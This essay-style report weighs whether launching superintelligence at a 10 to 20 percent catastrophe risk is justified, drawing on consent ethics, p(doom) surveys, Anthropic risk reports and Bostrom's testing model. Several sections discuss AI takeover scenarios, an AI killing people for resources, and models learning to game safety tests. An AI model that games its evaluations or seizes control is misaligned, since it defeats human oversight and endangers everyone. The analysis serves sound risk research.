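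The taxi story makes the case look easier than it is. For a passenger with 40 years left, a 1 percent chance of death takes away almost five months of life on average, so the jump is a very bad choice whether or not the driver asks. To test whether consent matters in itself, suppose the passengers have all swallowed poison and the only antidote is across the canal. The jump is now in their interest even at a 20 percent risk, but most people would still expect the driver to ask if there was time. A passenger who disagreed could also get out of the taxi, whereas people who object to superintelligence would have no way to avoid the risk.

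Häggström also puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. A company that can't tell whether the risk is 1 or 30 percent would therefore have to wait, whereas in an expected-value calculation it would use a figure in between.

He thinks companies can't currently meet this burden. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet in use, and a capable model might deceive its testers. The testers also have to run the model before they know it is safe to run. It is also unclear what a company would have to prove, because companies rarely state a measurable level of tolerable risk in their safety frameworks. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) write in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

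### A resignation at Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake, and said that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

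Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Both men think the danger is real, but Coxon left the industry over it, while Hubinger stayed and believes that Anthropic is "trying its best".

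Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. But he had worked there for only four months, and although he feared the company would have to compromise safety to keep ahead of its rivals, he had not seen it do so.

In a personal post quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026), Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, gave two reasons why people who believe this keep building: commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The fear of competitors is a serious argument. Suppose rivals would launch at a 20 percent risk whatever Anthropic did, and Anthropic's involvement would cut this to 18 percent. The people at risk might well agree to Anthropic's involvement if asked. They would be agreeing to a safer competitor in a race that was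 happening anyway, and could still object to the race.

Häggström accepts that such fears explain what the companies do, but not that they excuse it. History partly supports him. The founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI, so each attempt to put the technology in safer hands added another competitor.

Newport went further than Coxon in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treating Hubinger's post as a threat. That is an odd way to describe a warning from someone whose job is to prevent the disaster. But the consent objection does not depend on the post being a threat. If it is wrong to expose people to a 10 percent chance of death without asking them, it is wrong even if they all survive.

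### How much risk people would accept

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working on safety at OpenAI in 2023, coined the term "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* for the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk a person would accept to let AI development continue. He doesn't give his own figure but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits.

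Aaronson wrote that he might accept a risk of existential catastrophe as high as 2 percent, mainly out of curiosity. He wanted to know what we could learn from a future model about quantum gravity, consciousness or the deepest problems in mathematics. He was also gloomy about the world without AI because of climate change, war and the decline of democracy, and wanted to see whether AI could help.

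The 2 percent was the risk Aaronson said he would accept for the answers, but some readers took it for a forecast. He corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, then made a separate forecast that happened to be about the same. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2 percent, and the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity at least as high. On that basis he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. Aaronson is an enthusiast, but a risk of 10 to 20 percent would be five to ten times what he said he would accept for the answers. He could go ahead at those odds only if AI's other benefits raised his limit a great deal.

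A consent rule depends on the highest risk each person would accept, their Faust parameter, and nobody has to justify their answer. Asking for that number in the break-even formula would be circular. If everyone has a veto, the limit is the lowest Faust parameter in the world, which is surely zero. If a majority decides, the limit is the median.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports an Australian survey of 933 people. Half would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. The median respondent would therefore accept a risk of roughly 1 percent at most for those benefits. In Bostrom's simplest model, the extra 20 years alone would justify a 33 percent risk that everyone dies.

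In the same survey, 80 percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. If a catastrophe would kill everyone and success would bring very long lives, people now alive would gain from that cut only if the delay were shorter than about six years, because 62 million people die each year at present. Most respondents would therefore wait longer than their own life expectancy justifies. They may care about later generations or doubt that the benefits will come. They may also not have thought about the people who would die during the ten years, since the choice Noetel describes doesn't mention them.

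These answers only partly support Häggström's hunch that an average person would find the whole trade crazy. When one reader said they would accept a 1 percent risk and seriously consider 20 percent, Häggström replied that people should at least be asked. Australians seem to be about evenly divided on a 1 percent risk.

An answer to a pollster also falls far short of informed consent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June. Of those voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Voters who think extinction is likely but don't name AI as a top issue may feel powerless, or may never have thought of extinction as something they could vote about.

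### Planes, reactors and the first nuclear test

In Noetel's survey, 94 percent of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Aviation's design standard is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Noetel puts a passenger's risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. At that rate, a person would have to take about three million flights, or more than a hundred a day for 80 years, to reach a 10 percent chance of dying.

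Nuclear power is a closer parallel, because people who live near a reactor did not choose the risk the way a passenger does. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals under which reactor accidents should add no more than a tenth of 1 percent to a neighbour's risk of sudden death from other accidents. That limit is about 1 in 2 million a year. Hubinger's 10 percent over a decade is roughly 1 percent a year, or 20,000 times that limit.

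The comparisons with planes and reactors are less decisive than they look, because both have alternatives. A plane saves its passengers some hours, and they can take another if it is unsafe. A country that turns down a reactor can get its electricity elsewhere. If superintelligence is the only route to a much longer life, it is more like Bostrom's heart operation than a plane. But surgeons need the patient's consent, so medicine is no precedent for taking the risk on somebody else's behalf.

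Strict standards can also lead to deaths. Aaronson argues that opponents of nuclear power, certain they were doing good, made it so expensive that the world burned more fossil fuel instead.

Other differences from aviation also weaken the case for AI. Investigators use what they learn from each air crash to make later planes safer, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Aviation's risk figures also come from long records, while a 10 percent estimate from an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineers can't decide the acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI by themselves. It calls for setting the rate through public deliberation, which no major jurisdiction has begun.

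People considered a risk to everyone once before, in the 1940s, when physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found ignition very unlikely, but they ended their report by writing that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments make "further work on the subject highly desirable". Häggström stresses that the project went ahead with the first test in July 1945 despite these doubts. The report is dated 1946, so the people who approved the test may never have read that sentence, but they didn't ask the public. He finds similar caution in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI released the model even though it had only called it "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and had asked for further research.

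The physicists behind the Trinity test could largely calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere. They thought the probability was close to zero, and we now know that ignition was impossible. According to the writer Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would have stopped the project if the probability had been above about three in a million. The benefit was also smaller than that of AI, since the test was for a weapon to use in a war that their side was already winning. The test is a precedent for secretly taking a risk with everyone's life, but not for accepting a 10 percent risk.

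### A veto for everyone

If consent means what it does in medicine, each person can refuse. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose argument Häggström adopts, points out that this would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, such as a dam or an airport, because somebody always objects. Aaronson makes a similar point when he asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electricity and cars. But Hansson also thinks that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because without one, individuals can't opt out.

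One answer is to demand consent only for large risks that people do not impose on each other. Drivers endanger pedestrians slightly, but most pedestrians also travel by road, and everyone eats food that comes by lorry. A 10 percent chance of killing everybody is nothing like that, so a rule against imposing it would not have stopped the car. This does leave the problem of where to put the threshold. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 deaths on average, yet he isn't prepared to declare such a risk forbidden on that ground alone. (A threshold for each release would not be enough either, since small risks add up over many releases.)

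Delay is a harder problem for the consent requirement, because the people who will die while the world waits haven't consented to waiting. If losing the chance of a cure counts as having a risk imposed on you, then giving everyone a veto rules out both launching and waiting, and provides no guidance on which to choose.

The usual reply is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. A dying patient has no right to a treatment that might kill the neighbours, and a company that declines to build superintelligence wrongs nobody. This argument is persuasive for a company but less so for a government that forcibly stops others from building superintelligence, because the government is then acting against the dying patient, not just failing to save them. Even so, the difference between killing and failing to save is probably the best reason for treating the two kinds of missing consent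 differently.

### Contractualism and a chance of death

Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon set out in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, is the moral theory most concerned with what each person could accept. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately, so small benefits to a billion people can't add up to outweigh one person's death, as they can in an expected-value calculation.

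Contractualists disagree about how to judge a policy that exposes each person to only a chance of death. Some, including Johann Frick in a 2015 article, judge it by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. On this view, a vaccine that kills one child in a million is acceptable if it improves every child's chance of survival. Others give full weight to the objection of the child who dies, however unlikely that death was beforehand. This second view could rule out air travel and almost everything else, since any common activity eventually kills someone.

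Superintelligence will most likely kill nobody, but if it takes over, it might kill everybody. The number of people at risk makes little difference to a contractualist, because eight billion people who share a 20 percent risk do not have a stronger objection than one person who faces it alone. People who would never be born have no objection. If the benefit is only more money for people who already live comfortably, any of them could reasonably refuse a 20 percent chance of death, so a contractualist must reject the launch.

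If the benefit is a much longer life, contractualism can favor launching over waiting. Suppose a five-year delay would halve a 20 percent risk, and success would bring Bostrom's 1,400 years of life. A young adult gains about 140 years in expectation from the delay. Someone with four years left loses more than 1,100, because they will die before the launch. If the strongest objection decides the matter, the launch should go ahead, however many young people would prefer to wait. A contractualist can answer that an objection to being killed counts for more than an objection to not being saved, but it would have to count for about eight times as much to justify waiting.

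### Whether a majority is enough

Häggström would settle for consent from a solid majority of the world's population instead of giving everyone a veto. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

A majority can't consent for the minority the way a patient consents to surgery. But societies often have to make decisions that nobody can opt out of, including whether to go to war, and voting is the fairest method most of them have found. Voters would also share this danger, unlike a majority that votes to put a waste dump in somebody else's town. However, young people would have more years of life to lose, and children, who make up nearly a third of the world's people, could not vote.

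Requiring majority consent might mean a long wait. If the median voter everywhere accepted at most a 1 percent risk, as in Noetel's survey, and the risk started at 20 percent and fell by a tenth each year, a majority would agree to launch after about 28 years. Binder's model gives nearly the same wait, 29 years, for humanity as a whole, although the voters may not have considered future generations. Many people who would have voted to launch sooner would die during the wait.

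No institution can hold such a vote, so the decision is more likely to fall to national governments. After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Fortune reported. If Congress voted on it, its members would represent about 4 percent of the world's population. A decision to go ahead would put the other 96 percent at risk without their consent, though some of them would also die because of a decision to wait, if it held everywhere.

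## How far the 10 to 20 percent estimate can be trusted

A government asking voters to accept a 10 percent risk would have to explain where the number came from. Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is among the most quoted figures, but Axios reports that he told CNN that people who make such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a recent BBC interview in which Hinton called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

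### Who gave which number

Many of the dated quotations below come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It quotes only people who signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, so the sceptics are missing. *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) gives the more familiar figures for Hinton and Amodei. Harford adds forecasts from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. In AIRO, AI systems estimate the chance of AI disasters of various sizes.

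| Who and when | Estimate | Of what | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, 2011 | "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | extinction | within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner, 2023 | about 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | none given |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher, 2023 | 20% | most humans die | within 10 years of AI that makes human labour obsolete |
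| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | the same |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety, 2023 | over 80% | his p(doom) | none given |
| Hinton, 2024 | over 50% | "the existential threat" | none given |
| Hinton, reported in 2026 | 10–20% | extinction | within three decades |
| Amodei, reported in 2026 | 25% | the future goes "really, really badly" | none given |
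| Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade |
| Yampolskiy, reported in 2026 | 99.99% | his p(doom) | none given |
| AIRO's AI forecasters, 2026 | under 5% | AI kills about a billion people | by 2050 |

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, gives no number but told Axios that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind says that the chance is "not zero" and that saying more would be guessing.

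Christiano's two figures show how much an estimate depends on which event is being estimated. He gave both at the same time and with the same AI in mind, yet one is more than twice the other. Amodei's usual range of 10 to 25 percent is for a vaguer event. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes him applying it to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include a war or a pandemic that AI helped to cause.

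The same person's figure can also change a lot. Hendrycks said that his had been about 20 percent two years earlier. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton saying that if he were advising governments, he would tell them there is a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. It also quotes his figure of more than 50 percent. The two figures may differ partly because what Hinton believes differs from what he thinks it is reasonable to tell a government.

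People lose details when they repeat the numbers. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) fairly objects that no data support Hubinger's estimate, but she misstates his deadline as 2030, when he had said "within the next decade".

### The number the decision needs

In the break-even formula, p is the probability of catastrophe if a particular actor launches superintelligence at a particular time, with whatever precautions are ready by then. Most of the figures in the table are broader estimates of the probability that AI will lead to disaster in any way.

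A forecast for a fixed period includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in time, so AIRO's figure of under 5 percent by 2050 may be less reassuring than it looks next to Hinton's. Suppose there is a one in four chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2050, and that AI would kill a billion people only if someone did. A 5 percent forecast would then mean a 20 percent risk from building it, compared with a 5 percent risk if superintelligence were certain to arrive by 2050. Without knowing when AIRO's forecasters expect superintelligence, we can't tell whether they disagree with Hinton about its danger.

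A forecast also includes guesses about how people will respond. Suppose a forecaster thinks that launching now would carry a 40 percent risk. She sees a three in four chance that governments delay the launch until the risk is 10 percent, and a one in four chance that it goes ahead now. Her p(doom) is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 40, or 17.5 percent. If success is worth 1.25 times the status quo, the break-even risk is 20 percent, so someone who put her 17.5 percent into the formula would conclude that launching now is worth it. But she puts the risk of launching now at 40 percent. Her p(doom) is lower only because she thinks governments will probably delay the launch, so using it to argue against a delay would be a mistake.

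Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint, calling it "defeatist" to give one probability instead of several that each assume a different response from society. A person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it could but won't, and the two beliefs call for very different policies.

Christiano's and Legg's estimates are the closest to what we need for the decision, because both men assumed that somebody had built the AI. But they didn't specify who would build it or how soon, and both estimates are several years old.

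Extinction figures can also understate the risk of takeover. Hubinger's estimate leaves out any takeover that people survive, so his probability of takeover must be at least as high and might be much higher.

### What surveys of researchers add

In a survey, at least, many people answer the same question. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom contacted about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 18 percent to the worst outcome, an existential catastrophe, and 24 percent to the best.

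The average combines groups that gave very different estimates. Attendees of conferences on human-level AI put the chance of the worst outcome at 24 percent, while the world's most cited AI authors put it at 8 percent. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, and only 29 of the 100 most cited authors answered. The conference-goers had probably thought more about the question, but some had attended because they were already worried.

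In a 2022 survey of 738 people from two leading AI conferences, 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. In a 2023 survey, 38 percent did, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. The two surveys did not follow the same people, so the difference is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. Fewer than half gave 10 percent or more in either survey, so the median answer in both was below 10 percent. Several famous people who worry about AI typically give estimates of 10 to 20 percent, which is higher than the typical answer from AI researchers at the time.

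These results are out of date. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that recent misalignment incidents and faster progress have convinced a number of researchers and industry leaders that the danger of losing control is urgent enough to slow development soon. The respondents answered in 2023, before these developments.

### What today's models can tell us

Companies and outside evaluators have also begun to assess the danger from particular models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risk that its models act against people's intentions when the stakes are high. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the technology blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low".

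METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed that judgment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They found Anthropic's safeguards and its training in good behaviour much less persuasive. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

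Even an accurate rating is weak evidence about superintelligence if it depends on limited capabilities, because superintelligence would not have those limits. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its report's limitations, noting that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

The limits may not last long either. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. With much more access to Anthropic's data, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

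Someone can therefore consistently think, as Hubinger does, that today's AI is fairly safe and that superintelligence may kill everyone. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Hubinger called current risks low when he gave his estimate of more than 10 percent. Ten months earlier, writing as evhub in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he had called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

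Good results from current models should still give us some confidence about stronger ones, since a company that couldn't make weak models behave would be unlikely to succeed with strong ones. But Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, and no evaluator can yet say whether the risk from superintelligence would be 10 percent, 20 percent or well outside that range.

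### A single choice depends only on the average

If people choose once and can't reverse the choice, this much uncertainty doesn't make an expected-value calculation useless, and the calculation gives no reason to be more cautious because of it. One person may be certain that the risk is 20 percent, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 1 percent or 39 percent. Both estimates average 20 percent, so going ahead has the same expected value for both people.

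A small chance that the risk is very high can raise the average a lot. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the risk is 1 percent, but sees a 10 percent chance that the pessimists are right and it is 95 percent. Their average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 95, or 10.4 percent. A p(doom) of 10 percent can therefore come from a person who thinks superintelligence is almost certainly safe but may have misunderstood the problem. Evidence that settled the argument would move this person's estimate from about 10 percent to close to either 1 or 95 percent.

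The uncertainty matters much more if such evidence can arrive before the launch. Take Jones's case in which success is worth 1.41 times the status quo and the break-even risk is 29 percent. Suppose again that the true risk is equally likely to be 1 or 39 percent. Going ahead without knowing the true risk is worth 1.13 times the status quo. If a perfect test could reveal it first, people would go ahead at 1 percent, for a value of 1.40, and stay with the status quo at 39 percent, for a value of 1. The average is 1.20, so the test adds 0.07. That is more than half of the 0.13 gained by going ahead without it.

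Information is valuable only if it could change what people do. In Bostrom's go/no-go model, where the break-even risk is 97 percent, learning whether the risk is 1 or 39 percent would not change whether to launch, but it would change when. If safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the best choice in his basic timing model is to launch at once when the risk is 1 percent and to wait about seven years when it is 39 percent. Someone who knows only the average of 20 percent would wait eight months, which is too long if the risk is 1 percent and much too short if it is 39 percent.

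In this example, a free and perfect test would raise life expectancy by about 53 years, while choosing the best launch date without the test would raise it by less than one year. Even at the high death rate Bostrom uses, the test would be worth waiting almost two years for if the risk did not fall in the meantime.

### Bostrom's safety tests

No perfect test of a system's risk exists, so Bostrom also models imperfect ones. In his model, the system's true risk when it is first built is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and nobody knows which. He treats all seven as equally likely, so the average is 50 percent, much higher than the estimates this debate usually starts from.

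Research then lowers the risk on the schedule described earlier. Each time it has cut the risk by another fifth, the developers run a pass-or-fail test, which more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. In the version shown earlier, the tests come after about two months, seven months, 1.7 years and six years.

After each result, the developers update the probability of each of the seven levels using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The model's solution is a policy that specifies whether to launch or wait for every combination of time and belief, rather than a fixed launch date. A run of passes leads to an early launch, and failures lead to a longer delay.

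| True risk when the system first exists | Best wait if people know the risk | Average wait if they have to learn from tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 1.4 years |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 1.7 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 4.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 7.3 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 8.6 years |
| 99% | 6.3 years | 8.9 years |

Without tests, people do best by waiting 3.9 years, whatever the true risk. With tests, they launch the safest systems much sooner and the most dangerous ones much later. The average wait rises to about five years, the average risk at launch falls from 22.9 to 20.6 percent, and expected utility rises by 3.6 percent.

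Testing sometimes shortens the delay. If research in the five-year stage cuts the risk by 10 percent a year instead of 5, the tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the average risk at launch. People still do better overall, because those who get reassuring results no longer have to wait just in case. Bostrom says the gains are small partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He adds that real tests could show researchers what to work on.

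The tests are better at identifying very safe or very dangerous systems than at settling the usual argument about 10 or 20 percent. A system that starts at 20 percent risk waits only a year longer on average than one that starts at 5 percent. Bostrom doesn't include a 10 percent level, but we can make a rough calculation by assuming that the chance of failing a test equals the system's risk at that moment. A system that starts at 10 percent would then pass all four tests 78 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for one that starts at 20 percent. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would be only 56 percent confident of having the safer one after six years and four passes. The same tests would easily separate a system that starts at 1 percent, which would pass all four 98 percent of the time, from one that starts at 80 percent, which would do so 7 percent of the time.

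Even this may be too generous, because the model counts each passed test as independent evidence. Cotra points out that good scores on companies' current tests may only show that training taught AI systems to game them. If a system can recognise one test and behave well for it, it can probably do the same on the next, so the fourth pass would add almost no evidence beyond the first.

Bostrom also notes that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. If a company would launch even after a failed test, because it expects a rival to launch anyway, testing gives it only ideas for further research.

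## How bad a takeover would be, and how good its absence

The break-even formula depends on the value of each outcome as well as the probability of a takeover, and even a perfect safety test would measure only the probability. Most of the calculations so far have counted a takeover as 0, as if everyone would die, and every future without one as a success. But people might survive a takeover, or survive and wish they had died, and a world that avoids one can still go badly wrong.

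Suppose again that the status quo is worth 1 and the risk of takeover is 20 percent. If a takeover has the value T, going ahead beats never building superintelligence when success is worth more than

(1 − 0.2 × T)/0.8, which equals 1.25 − 0.25 × T.

| Value of a takeover | Success must exceed, at a 20% risk | At a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
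| −10 | 3.75 | 2.22 |

A value of 0.5 could represent a takeover that killed half of humanity and left everyone else living as they do now. A value of −1 would mean that the world after a takeover was as bad as today's is good.

### Why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

An AI that had taken over could kill people without hating them. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that living things contain energy the AI could use for something else, and that Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its power. The AI would also have a reason to get rid of people in particular, because they might build another superintelligence and killing them may be easier than watching them forever.

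Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that Earth is not safe just because an AI would lose little by sparing it. He is replying to optimists who say the solar system is big enough for an AI to leave Earth alone. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and he compares asking an AI for that light to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't pay unless he wants to.

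Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, thinks it matters a great deal that an AI would give up so little by keeping people alive. He guesses that an AI that kept Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month and lose between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Humanity spends much more than a trillionth of its resources (about $100 a year) on many things most people hardly care about, so even a slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough for an AI to spare them. Christiano put the chance that a takeover kills billions closer to 50 percent than 99 percent.

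Both sides agree that survival depends on whether the AI wants people to survive. Soares thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as making it share human goals fully. Christiano expects any mind's preferences to be messy, which leaves many ways for it to care a little about the civilisation that created it. Nobody has evidence that settles this. But Christiano's argument also depends on the AI valuing extra resources less as it gets more of them, as people do with money. A billionth of the reachable universe could still be a galaxy, and an AI that valued every galaxy equally would not give one up to satisfy a slight preference for human survival.

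### How many people would die

Ryan Greenblatt guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a takeover would kill, on average, about half of the people alive at the time, and that it would have about a one in four chance of causing extinction.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industry destroys the human habitat | 15% | about 30% of people die on average, including in extinctions |
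| The AI kills people to gain or keep power | 5%, if industry has not already caused extinction | about 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |
| The AI wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including extinctions |

For the first cause, industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He then assumes a 20 percent chance that a slight motive isn't enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or is racing against rival AIs. That gives people about a 70 percent chance of being safe from the expansion. He raises this to 75 percent because some AIs might care more or not want to expand quickly.

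The result depends heavily on the 85 percent. A commenter who accepted most of the reasoning thought there was at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care at all. If that is right, industrial expansion alone would probably kill nearly everyone in most takeovers. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort", so his numbers are more useful for showing what the estimate depends on than for predicting how many people would die.

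Even so, they show that the risk of takeover could be much higher than an extinction estimate such as Hubinger's, which is over 10 percent. If AI killed everyone only through takeovers, and only a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, the risk of takeover would be more than 40 percent. With a takeover worth 0.5, success would then have to be worth at least 1.33. Putting Hubinger's 10 percent straight into the formula, with extinction worth 0, gives only 1.11. So for a given extinction estimate, a better chance of surviving a takeover makes the gamble look worse, because it implies that takeover is more likely.

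When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he said he expects humans to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. Axios quoted him as adding that "most people could die" if that happened.

### Whether people would be worth keeping

An AI that cared nothing for people might still find them useful to trade with. The usual objection is that humans don't trade with ants, but Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that this is only because the two can't communicate. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in food, less than a human cleaner would cost. An AI could tell people what it wanted and what it would pay. But ants can do many things that humans can't, and Grace accepts that people may eventually have nothing comparable to offer an AI.

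*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare but wants the zinc that people produce. If people can punish theft, the AI trades with them, but this is hardly a takeover. If they can't punish it but can flee to a rival AI's territory, it takes less from them so that they stay. If one AI controls everything and nobody can leave, the outcome depends on how patient the AI is.

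Let G be what the AI gets by taking everything this year, and L what it gets each year after that, when people have little reason to produce. Let X be what it gets each year by taxing them lightly enough that they keep working. Let δ be how much it values a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. Taxing is at least as good as taking everything if

δ × (G − L) ≥ G − X.

With invented values of 10 for G, 1 for L and 4 for X, the AI taxes people if δ is at least two-thirds. An AI that doesn't age would probably be patient, so Thompson expects it to rule as a "rational autocrat". It might enslave people, but it would give them food, health care and education if this made them more productive. If the AI had only one chance to take anything, people could refuse to produce more than they needed until it paid them in advance. A fairly patient AI would pay, but an impatient one would ignore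 them and leave them at subsistence.

The model's weak point is its assumption that L, what the AI gets each year after it takes everything, is small because nothing replaces the people who stop working. If the AI could use their land and energy for machines that yielded 5 a year, L would be larger than X, and the AI would prefer to take everything however patient it was.

Thompson replies that even an AI better at everything might leave simple work to people and spend its own effort on harder problems. Economists call this comparative advantage. Yudkowsky answers that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory when cars arrived, because a horse's work can be worth less than the hay it eats. He and Soares write in *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online supplement to their book, that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Thompson's model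 is therefore a reason to expect people to survive while the AI still needs them, which might not be long. Thompson suggests that people could offer a self-sufficient AI something in return for limiting the harm it does, but it's hard to think what that would be.

### What survival would be worth

Survivors of a takeover might live very well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence that decided to keep humanity would have no reason to provide for it badly, within the resources it set aside. Suppose a takeover killed half of humanity and gave everyone else Bostrom's 1,400 years. Life expectancy would be 700 years instead of 40, so his simplest model, which counts only years of life, would favor launching over never launching even if a takeover were certain. Most people would surely object to the killing and to the survivors' loss of freedom, which the model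 leaves out.

For people who care mainly about the long future, whether humans survive a takeover makes much less difference to how bad it would be. Greenblatt thinks that whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 percent of people should make little difference to what anyone does now, because humans would lose control of the future either way. Soares has given the question little thought for the same reason, though he does not rule out that humanity would have a small future after a takeover. A commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the galaxies.

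### A world run by AI

Some people think that a world without humans could be good. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI killed everyone and "humans are not the final form of intelligent life". Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, once called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital beings. Yudkowsky and Soares quote both men in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*

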